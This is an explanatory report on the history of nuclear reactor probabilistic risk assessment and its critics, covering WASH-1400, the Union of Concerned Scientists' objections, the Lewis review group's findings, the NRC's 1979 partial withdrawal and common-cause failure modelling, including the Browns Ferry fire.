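# Activist and social-science critiques of reactor probabilistic risk assessment

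## What is a reactor probabilistic risk assessment?

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a calculation of how often a complex system will have serious accidents, and with what consequences. Analysts base it on the failure rates of the system's parts and of the people who run it. Nuclear engineers turned to the method because they had almost no accidents to count. The first full PRA of a reactor was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, after its director, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. When Rasmussen's team finished, commercial reactors of the type they analysed had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was long enough to rule out a meltdown every few reactor-years, but too short to distinguish a rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years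 from one per million.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating US reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975, now uses PRA routinely alongside engineering judgment. People have disputed the value of PRA estimates since the first ones appeared.

### How the calculation works

Analysts use "risk" to mean a combination of probability and consequence. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short official history, gives the definition that John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan introduced in 1981, which consists of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

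Rasmussen's team used a simpler formula for risk, frequency multiplied by size, and illustrated it with cars. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, which makes about 50,000 deaths a year. In a population of 200 million, each person's yearly risk was 2.5 in 10,000. The formula gives the same answer for one death every year as for 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years. The team knew that the public does not see the two as equal, so they also drew curves showing how the probability of an accident falls as the number of deaths rises.

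Analysts can find the frequency of car accidents by counting them. For an accident that nobody has seen, they break the event into steps that people have seen. Presumably no one has ever tossed fifty heads in a row with a fair coin, but we can calculate the chance by multiplying 0.5 by itself fifty times, which gives about one in a million billion. A reactor accident is harder because the steps differ from one another and one failure can make the next more likely. Analysts use two kinds of diagram to keep track of the steps.

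An event tree starts from one disturbance and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Take a reactor that loses its outside electricity supply. The reactor shuts down and the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay goes on heating the fuel, and something has to carry that heat away. Suppose that the cooling pumps need electricity, and that two backup generators stand ready, either of which can run them. All the figures here are illustrative:

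- The plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
- Each generator fails to run 3% of the time when the plant needs it.
- If both fail, there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats.

If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. The tree then has three endings.

| What happens after outside power fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
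|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs; the core stays cool | 0.1 × 0.9991 | 0.09991 |
| Both generators fail; power returns in time | 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.9 | 0.000081 |
| Both generators fail; power does not return in time; the core is damaged | 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.1 | 0.000009 |

The last line is 9 in a million a year, or one accident in roughly 110,000 reactor-years. The method is attractive because no plant has run for anywhere near that long, yet an operator could check each of the three inputs against a few years or decades of records. Its weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently, since a shared cause such as a fire can stop both at once.

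If a utility has tested enough generators, it can get a figure like 3% by counting the failures. Often there are too few records, so analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from one failure and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The causes are joined by "gates". An OR gate means any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

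Rasmussen's team illustrated the gates with the power supply to a plant's safety systems, which need alternating current to drive them and direct current to control them. If each current fails with probability 0.001, the OR gate gives 0.002 as the probability of losing the power supply. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so those two failures are joined by an AND gate. The analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in an event with a known failure rate, such as a valve sticking or a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position after a test.

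Fault trees supply the probability at each branch of the event tree, and the event tree gives the frequency of each path to an accident, called an accident sequence. Analysts add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in an overheated and damaged core. The sum is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year. In the 1970s analysts usually spoke of "core melt", and Rasmussen's team assumed for simplicity that a core either melted completely or not at all.

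One of the team's real sequences is similar to the example above. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the team estimated that outside power would fail 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup system that feeds cooling water would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and there was a 0.2 chance that outside power would stay off for more than about an hour. Multiplying these figures gives 6 in a million per reactor-year.

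The middle figure already reflects a dependency, because the same cooling system would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000 if outside power were available. Much of the difference arose because Surry's two reactors shared one of their diesel generators, which could serve only one of them in a blackout. The team then judged that, about half the time after the core melted, power would return soon enough to run the equipment that protects the containment, the nearly leaktight building around the reactor. In the other half, the containment had a 0.6 chance of bursting under pressure. The resulting estimate for a melted core followed by one of the larger releases of radioactivity was about 2 in a million per reactor-year.

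### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted probabilities

The AEC had licensed reactors for years without probabilistic risk assessment. Its engineers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a large pipe break, and required each plant to have equipment that could cope with them. They left out accidents they judged too unlikely to be credible, such as a meteor strike, without calculating the probabilities.

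That approach left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) poorly placed to answer when people asked how bad an accident could be. In 1957, at the request of a congressional committee considering how to insure the industry, the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, which became known as WASH-740. The report, written at Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated the effects of the worst accident at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the totals were up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

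WASH-740 had no method for calculating how likely a major reactor accident was. It relied on a poll of experts, some of whom refused to give a number, and the AEC settled on "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year. The AEC also conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. The report's estimates of the consequences alarmed the public, and opponents of nuclear power quoted them for years.

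*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes the AEC's next attempt, an update that Congress requested in 1964. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC tried to put this in context by estimating the probability of an accident, and got two estimates. A contractor working from sparse operating data could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in every 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

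By the early 1970s, reactor engineers had begun to borrow fault trees, which Bell Laboratories had devised in 1962 for the US missile program. The AEC could also no longer promise that a melted core would stay inside the building, because its advisers had realized in 1966 that molten fuel in the large new reactors might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, then the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that from that point the case for safety rested on severe accidents being improbable rather than harmless.

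Political pressure also helped bring about a new study. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update, the AEC refused and promised the new study instead. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the most severe accidents out of its environmental impact statements.

People inside the AEC hoped for different things from the new study. Its general manager thought the report would "bury WASH-740", according to a staff member's notes. Saul Levine, who ran the study from day to day, wanted a tool for regulators. Rasmussen warned before he was hired that the result would suffer from "a significant lack of precision". Levine's goal required less accuracy than the general manager's. A regulator can learn which pump matters most even if the estimate of total risk has a large error, but reassuring the public requires the total to be right.

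### The Reactor Safety Study

The work began in the summer of 1972 and took three years. The *Reactor Safety Study* reports that it involved 60 people and various consultants, took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it as a consultant to the AEC. About ten of the participants were AEC employees, and the rest came mainly from national laboratories, private companies and universities. The AEC published a draft in August 1974. Before the final version appeared in October 1975, Congress abolished the AEC, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC took over the study.

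The team analysed two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 was a pressurized water reactor of 788 electrical megawatts, and Peach Bottom Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a boiling water reactor of 1,065. Each was the largest of its type then about to start operation. The team extrapolated from these two to the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980. They acknowledged that designs differed from plant to plant, but argued that the extrapolation would overstate the risk, because safety requirements had tightened since engineers began designing the two plants in 1966. They advised against extending the results beyond 100 reactors or about five years. They also left sabotage out of the totals because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

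The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated the chance of a core melt at 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year at Surry and 3 in 100,000 at Peach Bottom, and gave the average as 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, that meant a one in 200 chance each year that one of them would melt. The study described its estimate as "somewhat higher" than the often-quoted figure of one in a million, although it was fifty times higher.

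The sources of the danger were also unexpected. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but at Surry that contributed only about 3 in a million to the total. Breaks between half an inch and two inches across contributed about 20 in a million, because they were ten times as likely as a large rupture and the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable.

The team stated their uncertainty. For most of the failure rates in the fault trees, they used a range whose top was 10 or 100 times its bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to see how far the results would spread. For core melt, the team gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, six times their main estimate, and wrote that the true value "would almost certainly not exceed" it. At that rate, 100 reactors would produce a melted core about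 every 33 years. For the accident curves as a whole, they put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way for the probabilities and four for the number of deaths.

The team was more reassuring about consequences. A core melt would kill many people only if it coincided with a large release, bad weather and a crowded area downwind. The team worked through 140,000 combinations of the three. The most likely result of a core melt was less than one death and less than $1 million in damage outside the plant. The worst case they reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. These counts covered only deaths within about a year, and the team estimated later cancer deaths separately. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, they estimated 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, in a population where 17,000 people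 a year would die of cancer anyway.

The study estimated that meltdowns were more likely than experts had assumed but much less deadly than WASH-740 had suggested. Its executive summary presented the lower death estimates first and compared them with everyday risks, and this summary drew much of the criticism. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, after a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis had reported on the study.

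This report covers three groups of critics. Activist scientists, especially those of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group founded in 1969, attacked the calculations themselves. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) is their longest critique. Sociologists doubted that anyone could break down the behaviour of operators, managers and whole organizations into failure rates like those of pumps and valves. Philosophers asked whether anyone can know probabilities this small, and whether choosing which harms to count already partly decides which risks to accept.

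## What did critics find wrong with the Reactor Safety Study?

The AEC sent out a draft of the study for comment in August 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages in response, according to Hendrie (1979), a statement by the NRC chairman. That statement ended more than four years of argument. In it, the NRC disowned the study's estimate of overall risk but endorsed wider use of its method. Some of the critics' charges had held up much better than others.

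### The joint report of 1974

The UCS and the Sierra Club, a conservation group, made one of the harshest early comments. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and a founder of the UCS, wrote it with Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Gruss reports in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* that they put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's prediction.

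James MacKenzie, who chaired the UCS, blamed the gap on the method, which he said had already failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the joint report, blamed the AEC's study team, whom he described as people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise".

The factor of 400 is hard to believe if it applies only to the chance of a meltdown. At 400 times the study's final estimate, a core would melt once in 50 reactor-years, and commercial reactors should already have had around four meltdowns instead of none. The charge is more plausible if much of the factor concerns how often radioactivity escapes after a meltdown and how many people it harms.

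Bartel's account of aerospace supports MacKenzie's point. NASA took up fault trees in the 1960s, got numbers with very large uncertainties, and began to back away from the method just as the nuclear industry was adopting it. Rasmussen's team answered in an appendix to the final report with a chart of 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the predicted one. But this was a weak test of a method for combining thousands of components. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the successes were for simple systems such as meters and switches, where a single component with a known failure rate determines the result.

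Doubts came from within the AEC as well as from opponents of nuclear power. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972 as the study was starting, wrote in the method's early days that he and his colleagues were "skeptical that adequate failure rate data are available". A task force of the AEC's regulatory staff also reviewed the draft with some outside help, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) sent the task force's comments to Rasmussen that December.

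The Environmental Protection Agency and a study group of the American Physical Society also responded. The physicists mainly examined reactor safety in general, and in 1975 they concluded that a major accident would probably do more harm to health than experts had thought. Harold Lewis chaired the group, and the NRC later asked him to evaluate the finished Reactor Safety Study.

Kendall and Moglewer also accused the AEC of misusing the draft. They wrote that in the AEC's summaries for the public, "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished". This mattered because Congress was about to consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, and the draft was part of the case for renewal.

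### Congress and the 1977 critique

The NRC released the final version in October 1975, and its chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work". Congressman Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, was less impressed and held hearings on the study in June 1976. In January 1979, he said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that many scientists were unhappy with the study and that its supporters had used it to help pass Price-Anderson.

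Udall's staff published their observations in January 1977. In March, Udall asked the NRC to convene a group that included some critics to write a new summary. The NRC refused, saying that the summary represented its authors' views and that a second version would not change that. It offered an independent review instead. Udall accepted, but insisted that the reviewers concentrate on "what the Reactor Safety Study does and does not tell us" about safety.

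The reviewers were just starting work when the Union of Concerned Scientists published *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* in August 1977. Kendall, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were the main authors in a group of 13, and the report ran to about 200 pages. Its restrained preface says that the country had 63 nuclear plants, that some planners wanted 1,000 by the end of the century, and that "informed technical opinion divides" on whether the safety measures were adequate.

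The book's most damaging material came from internal AEC documents, which the UCS had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The environmental group Friends of the Earth (FOE) printed excerpts with a strongly worded introduction. According to FOE's *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished by Union of Concerned Scientists*, the documents showed that the AEC had "deliberately skewed" the study to reach a predetermined conclusion. The introduction added that AEC and NRC personnel had largely staffed the study and carried it out at the agency's headquarters.

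The claim about staffing does not fit the study's own account, in which only about ten of the 60 participants were AEC employees. The broader complaint about independence was better founded, because Levine was one of those employees and Rasmussen had previously done contract work for the AEC.

Much of the UCS's case rested on the study's handling of quality assurance, the inspections and records meant to ensure that a plant is built and run as designed. Fault trees describe the plant as drawn, so if a contractor has installed the wrong part or run two supposedly separate cables through the same tray, the real plant may be less safe than calculated. The UCS presented quality assurance as a "case study" in how the study team dealt with awkward problems.

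The key documents, two memoranda by team member E. Gilbert, set out two approaches. Under Approach A, the team would gather only evidence that quality assurance was adequate. Under Approach B, it would examine the deficiencies that AEC inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred B but warned that audits record mostly failures, so a fair-minded reader might wonder whether the overall situation was much worse. The team wrote a long section on quality assurance but left it out of the final report.

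Daniel Ford, the executive director of the UCS, stated the conclusion that the book had left to its readers. He told the review group that the study team had deliberately avoided collecting information that might show safety systems to be unreliable. Lewis asked whether he meant that they had dishonestly closed their minds to the data, and Ford said he did.

### The Lewis review

The NRC set up the Risk Assessment Review Group on July 1, 1977. It asked the group to clarify what the study had and had not achieved, to assess the outside comments and the team's responses to them, to survey the state of risk assessment, and to recommend whether and how regulators should use it.

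Lewis drew up the list of members with Levine, who had managed the study and by then directed the NRC's research office. It was odd for Levine to help choose the study's reviewers, but they were not a friendly group. They included Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who had served with Lewis on the physicists' study, William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. Another member, Herbert Kouts, had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then at the NRC. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

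After a year of work, the seven members agreed that the method was sound. They thought it wrong to call fault trees and event trees fundamentally flawed, since the trees are "just an implementation of logic". They objected to what Rasmussen's team had put into the trees.

The group was "unable to define" whether the study's central number, the probability of a core melt, was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. The study team had given operators too little credit for improvising during an accident and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities out of regulatory habit, both of which would make the estimate too high. In the other direction, the team might have missed accident sequences, and it had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event such as a fire disables several supposedly independent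 parts.

The group had no such hesitation about the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the team's range, a factor of five either way, was too narrow, though they could not say by how much. They gave several reasons:

- The data were thin. In places the team had derived a whole range of possible failure rates from a few observations.
- Some of the statistics were wrong, above all a formula for common-cause failures that took the square root of two guesses multiplied together.
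- The team had extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the range. Peach Bottom had an automatic pump shutoff that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, and many reactors had no such device in 1975.
- The team had dismissed fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error as minor contributors to the risk. The group was not convinced, and a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 had made the first of these harder to dismiss.

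The group did not accept every criticism of the data. Some critics had objected to the use of failure rates from outside the nuclear industry, but the group thought this was the best the team could have done, and better than relying on the industry's short record alone.

The group was more sympathetic to the critics on cancer. The Reactor Safety Study had assumed that a dose of radiation adds a certain number of cancers regardless of how common cancer already is. Several critics preferred to assume that radiation multiplies the existing rate, which rises steeply with age. Applying that assumption to all cancers would make the predicted number 1.5 times higher if the effect lasted 30 years and four times higher if it lasted for life. The group, which had no biologists, did not choose between the two models but said that the study should have allowed for the second.

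#### Peer review

The group sharply criticized how the team had dealt with its critics. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and anyone checking a calculation had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another. The time between the draft and the final version was also too short for a proper review. One company's reviewer told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies he had found in the draft remained in the final version.

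Some of the team's replies were wrong. When commenters worried about contaminated groundwater, the team gave the example of a fairly small river, where it said radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis's group redid the calculation with the study's own figures and found that the strontium would exceed the limit by a factor of ten. Several reviewers also asked the team to label a chart in the executive summary "early fatalities" rather than "fatalities", because it left out later deaths from cancer, but the team did not make the change.

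The group thought part of the NRC staff had become defensive, at worst to the point of a "siege mentality". The group had some sympathy, because in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anyone sent in, and the sensible comments got lost. But they still thought the staff should have learned to tell the sensible comments from the rest.

#### Von Hippel's footnotes

Von Hippel signed the report but recorded two reservations in footnotes. He agreed that the logic of the trees was sound, but doubted that anyone could apply it to something as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was "well below the limit set by experience".

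By 1978, reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record could only show that the chance of a melt was below roughly one in 100 per reactor-year, so confidence in the study's far lower figure had to come from the calculation. Von Hippel's colleagues disagreed about whether the study team had missed any important accident sequences. Some thought that missed sequences could raise the estimated risk by at most a small multiple, since none large enough to double it had been found in the three years since publication. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

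#### The quality-assurance charges

The group sided with the study team on Ford's accusation, but von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the report. The others reasoned that the team had rejected the dishonest option, because Gilbert had recommended Approach B, which could lead to an honest conclusion. They said even considering Approach A "deserves strong disapprobation", but they found the charge of dishonesty "without merit" and refused to treat the episode as evidence about the integrity of the whole study.

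The evidence the group printed raises more doubt than this ruling suggests. Gilbert had described Approach B as a way to "reach a finding" that AEC audits had caught all the major deficiencies and that these had been corrected. So the better option also aimed at a preferred conclusion, even if he wanted the records to support it. The team said the missing section was not relevant to the task, but Gilbert gave the group a different explanation. He said Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit it, and remarked on "how easily these same facts could have been misused in damaging ways". This suggests that at least one member of the team was thinking about how opponents would use the material, though it does not prove that anyone falsified a result.

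The group took the engineering problem behind the charge seriously. They listed defects that inspectors had found in real plants, including pumps at Surry that lacked the inlet water pressure the manufacturer specified. They did not know how much such defects raise the chance of a core melt.

The rulings on the main UCS charges, from both 1974 and 1977, were as follows.

| UCS charge | Ruling by Lewis's group |
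|---|---|
| The method itself is unreliable | Rejected, though the group found serious faults in how the team applied it |
| The risk is over 400 times the draft's figure | No ruling, because the group examined only the final version |
| Summaries for the public played down the uncertainty | Upheld for the executive summary |
| The numbers cannot show that reactors are very safe | Largely upheld: the group warned against uncritical use of the absolute figures, but did not find the true risk to be higher |
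| The team dishonestly kept out evidence on quality assurance | Rejected, without von Hippel |
| Poor quality assurance could add substantially to the risk | Left open |

### The defenders' replies

Rasmussen defended nuclear safety in *Nuclear power*, a magazine article subtitled "safe by any measure", while several states were considering a moratorium on new plants. He cited a record of public safety over several thousand reactor-years. That total must include many reactors unlike the ones he had studied. Lewis's group counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors, plus some 2,000 for the Navy's reactors, whose relevance they doubted. Rasmussen may not have disputed the main finding against him, that the study had understated its uncertainty. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Rasmussen accepted it.

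Levine's side is preserved mainly in the team's formal answers to comments. The team answered criticism about missing accident sequences by saying that it had estimated the ones it left out and that together they added little. Lewis's group saw no reason to doubt this but had not checked it. The reply also covers only sequences the team had thought of.

The strongest defence of the study's numbers came from the industry. EPRI compared its own earlier reviews of the study with the Lewis report and found that they agreed on most points, but not on the overall direction of the error or the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. Lewis's group had declined to say whether the study overstated or understated the risk. EPRI concluded that the study could have understated it by a factor of less than 4, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12.

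EPRI also concluded that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13, so the industry's own reviewers agreed with the critics that the study was falsely precise. They could remain optimistic because they had lowered the central estimate by almost as much as they had widened the range around it.

In the dispute over emergency shutdown, the estimated chance of failure could depend heavily on a single event. Inspectors at a German reactor had found that all the new relays in the shutdown circuit were faulty because a plastic coating had not cured properly. Using that one case and 659 reactor-years of experience, Lewis's group put the chance of a failed shutdown at four to five times the study's estimate. A similar problem had also come up in testing at a plant in Minnesota, so the German case may not have been just bad luck.

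EPRI had an obvious interest in the answer, and Loewenstein, who directed its work on nuclear safety analysis, had just endorsed a report's conclusion that nobody could tell whether the estimate was high or low. Neither fact makes EPRI wrong. People who largely agreed about the study's flaws could still disagree about whether correcting them would raise or lower the estimated risk.

### The NRC's statement of January 1979

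The NRC accepted the findings of Lewis's group in a statement on January 18, 1979, which Hendrie sent to Udall and two other committee chairmen. The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said it "does not regard as reliable" the study's "numerical estimate of the overall risk of reactor accident".

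The commission did not withdraw the study itself. It told the staff to go on using individual parts where the data were good enough, and it supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". The instructions to the staff set out what this meant in practice:

- Anyone requesting the study would also get the Lewis report and the new statement, and the NRC would send both to everyone known to have a copy already.
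- Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision.
- Staff who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty, and the difficulty of having much confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience".
- The staff had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study, so that the commission could decide whether that reliance was justified.

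The third instruction is essentially von Hippel's objection. His colleagues had left it in a footnote, and four months later it was NRC policy.

The two sides read the statement differently, and each reading had some basis in the text. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report a few days later, Kendall said the statement had "essentially demolished" the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. John Taylor, who ran Westinghouse's reactor division, said the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement, since it planned to use the techniques more.

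Kendall said he did not consider the study dishonest, though Ford had told the review group otherwise. He also said the uncertainties were now so large that no one could rule out that reactors were "genuinely unsafe", but conceded that this "may not even be true". The UCS wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating reactor, and Kendall thought some should shut down. Lewis did not think his report justified a re-examination on that scale. He thought it showed that people knew less than they had believed about how safe nuclear power was, not that it was less safe.

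## Did the numbers convey false certainty?

The Lewis review and the utilities' own research institute agreed that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty. A wider uncertainty range could have accounted for thin data, but not for sources of error the study hadn't considered. Critics argued that Rasmussen's team had left out some of the largest ones: failures with a shared cause, models that did not fit the plant, and overconfidence among the experts who supplied missing figures.

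### Failures with a shared cause

Reactor designers install backup equipment and arrange the plant so that several things must go wrong before the fuel is in danger. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, so that the accident has a probability of one in a million. The first two failures will also coincide about a hundred times for every accident, giving engineers many chances to notice the problem and fix it. A shared cause such as a fire or a manufacturing defect can remove both benefits, because it may produce all three failures at once, without earlier warning.

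The fiercest argument about shared causes concerned control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail in a boiling water reactor. They had a measured figure of about one in 10,000 for a single rod, but none for three together. So they calculated a low answer and a high answer and took a value in between, a procedure known as the square-root bounding model:

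- For the low answer, they assumed that the rods fail independently. Multiplying one in 10,000 by itself three times gives 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.
- For the high answer, they assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all of them fail. That gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶, which is one in a million.
- For their estimate, they multiplied the two answers and took the square root, which gives 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

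The square root gives the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. The team used that scale because they described almost every uncertain quantity in the study with a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on that scale. If the low and high answers are equally far from the middle of the curve, the middle is their geometric mean. An ordinary average of the same two answers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the geometric mean.

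Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They called the low answer absurdly low, and they saw no reason to think that the high answer was equally far from the truth in the other direction, or that the curve was lognormal. The choice of low answer strongly affected the estimate. If the team had chosen 10⁻¹⁰ instead, their estimate would have been ten times higher, without any new evidence about control rods. The ordinary average would hardly have changed.

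Even if we accept the lognormal curve and take the two answers as its 5th and 95th percentiles, the median is one in a billion but the mean is about seven in a million, which is higher than the team's high answer. The mean is so large because the curve leaves a small chance that the true probability is far higher than the median, and the expected number of failures depends on the mean. Some readers of the study had mistaken its medians for means, and the review treated this as a fault of presentation more than of statistics. That seems fair for most of the study's inputs, but here the mean is nearly 7,000 times the median.

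According to the review, the control rods attracted attention because the mathematics was so clear, not because they mattered more to the study's conclusions than other disputed items. In most of the other disputes, each side could only say that the other was wrong. Even so, the review said the NRC's staff should have stopped defending the calculation long before. Where data were this poor, it preferred to report only a lower and an upper bound, check that they were close enough together to be useful, and carry both through the rest of the calculation.

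#### The beta-factor model

Analysts adopted a simpler repair, the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twins. If each of two components fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers components failing from separate causes. In this report's opening example, two backup generators each failed 3% of the time, and the plant had a damaged core 9 times in a million years. If the generators share 5% of their failures, the probability that both fail rises from 0.0009 to 0.0015 + 0.0008, or about 0.0023. The frequency of core damage rises to about 23 in a million years, and shared failures account for 15 of the 23.

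The table gives the result for other values of β, and for a plant with a third generator.

| Share of generator failures with a common cause (β) | Core damage per million years, two generators | Core damage per million years, three generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 12 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 23 | 15 |
| 10% | 37 | 30 |

Adding a third generator makes the plant 33 times safer if the generators fail independently, but removes only about a third of the risk if they share 5% of their failures. An analyst who ignores shared causes will therefore underestimate the risk most at plants with the most spares, which are also the plants with the lowest calculated risk.

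The beta-factor model is much less sensitive to guesswork than the square root was. Raising β from 1% to 10% only triples the answer for two generators, whereas the two control-rod answers differed by a factor of a million. The model also shows how low the study's control-rod estimate was. With β at 1%, it gives the team's high answer of one in a million, whereas the study reported one in a billion.

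Analysts still have to choose β. Shared failures are rare, so they usually pool records from many plants, and the plant they are studying may be better or worse than the pool. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group, which overstates the chance that a plant with four generators will lose all of them. Later versions allow for a cause that disables only some units.

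A more serious limit is that analysts normally apply β to groups of similar components, but a fire can disable a pump, a valve and a gauge that have nothing in common except the route of their cables. Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes only in accident sequences it had already selected for other reasons. Defenders argued that this was enough, since a shared cause can melt the core only through a sequence that ends in a melted core. Lewis and colleagues agreed with the logic but pointed out that the team had dropped many such sequences as too improbable, and that a shared cause might make one of them probable.

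They recommended working directly on the causes and listed eight, including fires, earthquakes, floods, explosions and sabotage. They argued that if a plant had an adequate defence against each, much of the debate about formulas would be irrelevant. This is sensible advice for floods and earthquakes, but the list also included "human error", which is hardly a single cause that anyone can guard against once.

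### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama who was using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the sealant around some electrical cables. The fire disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of different systems apart.

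According to Lewis and colleagues, the situation was at its worst after five and a half hours. By then the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. Only a pump for driving the control rods was still supplying water, and it was too small to keep the core covered for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

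The team added an analysis of the fire to its final report and put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at one in 300. Part of that calculation concerned the valves, seven of which had failed early while the other four had lasted the full five and a half hours. An earlier failure of those four would have been more dangerous, because the reactor was boiling off its water faster then. To estimate the chance of that, the team assumed that the valves failed at random at a constant rate, and used the one observed time, five and a half hours, as the average. The standard formula gives a 63% chance that the valves would have failed in less than five and a half hours.

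But the valves failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the operators had opened and closed them so often that the tank ran out. The timing was not random, since it depended on how much air the tank held and how fast the operators used it. The reviewers compared the calculation to applying the same formula to a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol, which would give it about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

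The mistake probably exaggerated the danger from the valves. The reviewers had similar doubts about the calculated repair times, but the error there may have understated the danger, because this type of formula allows repairs faster than anyone could make them.

The one in 300 chance of a core melt after such a fire matters a good deal to the study's total. Large commercial reactors had one fire this serious in their first 300 or so reactor-years. Multiplying that rate by the one in 300 chance gives about 11 core melts per million reactor-years from such fires, roughly a fifth of the study's estimate for all causes. If the chance was really one in 30, fires alone would contribute about twice as much as everything the study had counted. A single fire is a poor basis for either figure, but the total could clearly depend on a number that the team had calculated with the wrong model.

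Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether the figure of one in 300 was right. They doubted that anyone could call the Browns Ferry fire a "near miss" without first identifying what had been left to chance. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because it could as easily have landed on you, but a car that passes within five feet on a two-way street is not, because someone is steering it. They found few elements of chance at Browns Ferry.

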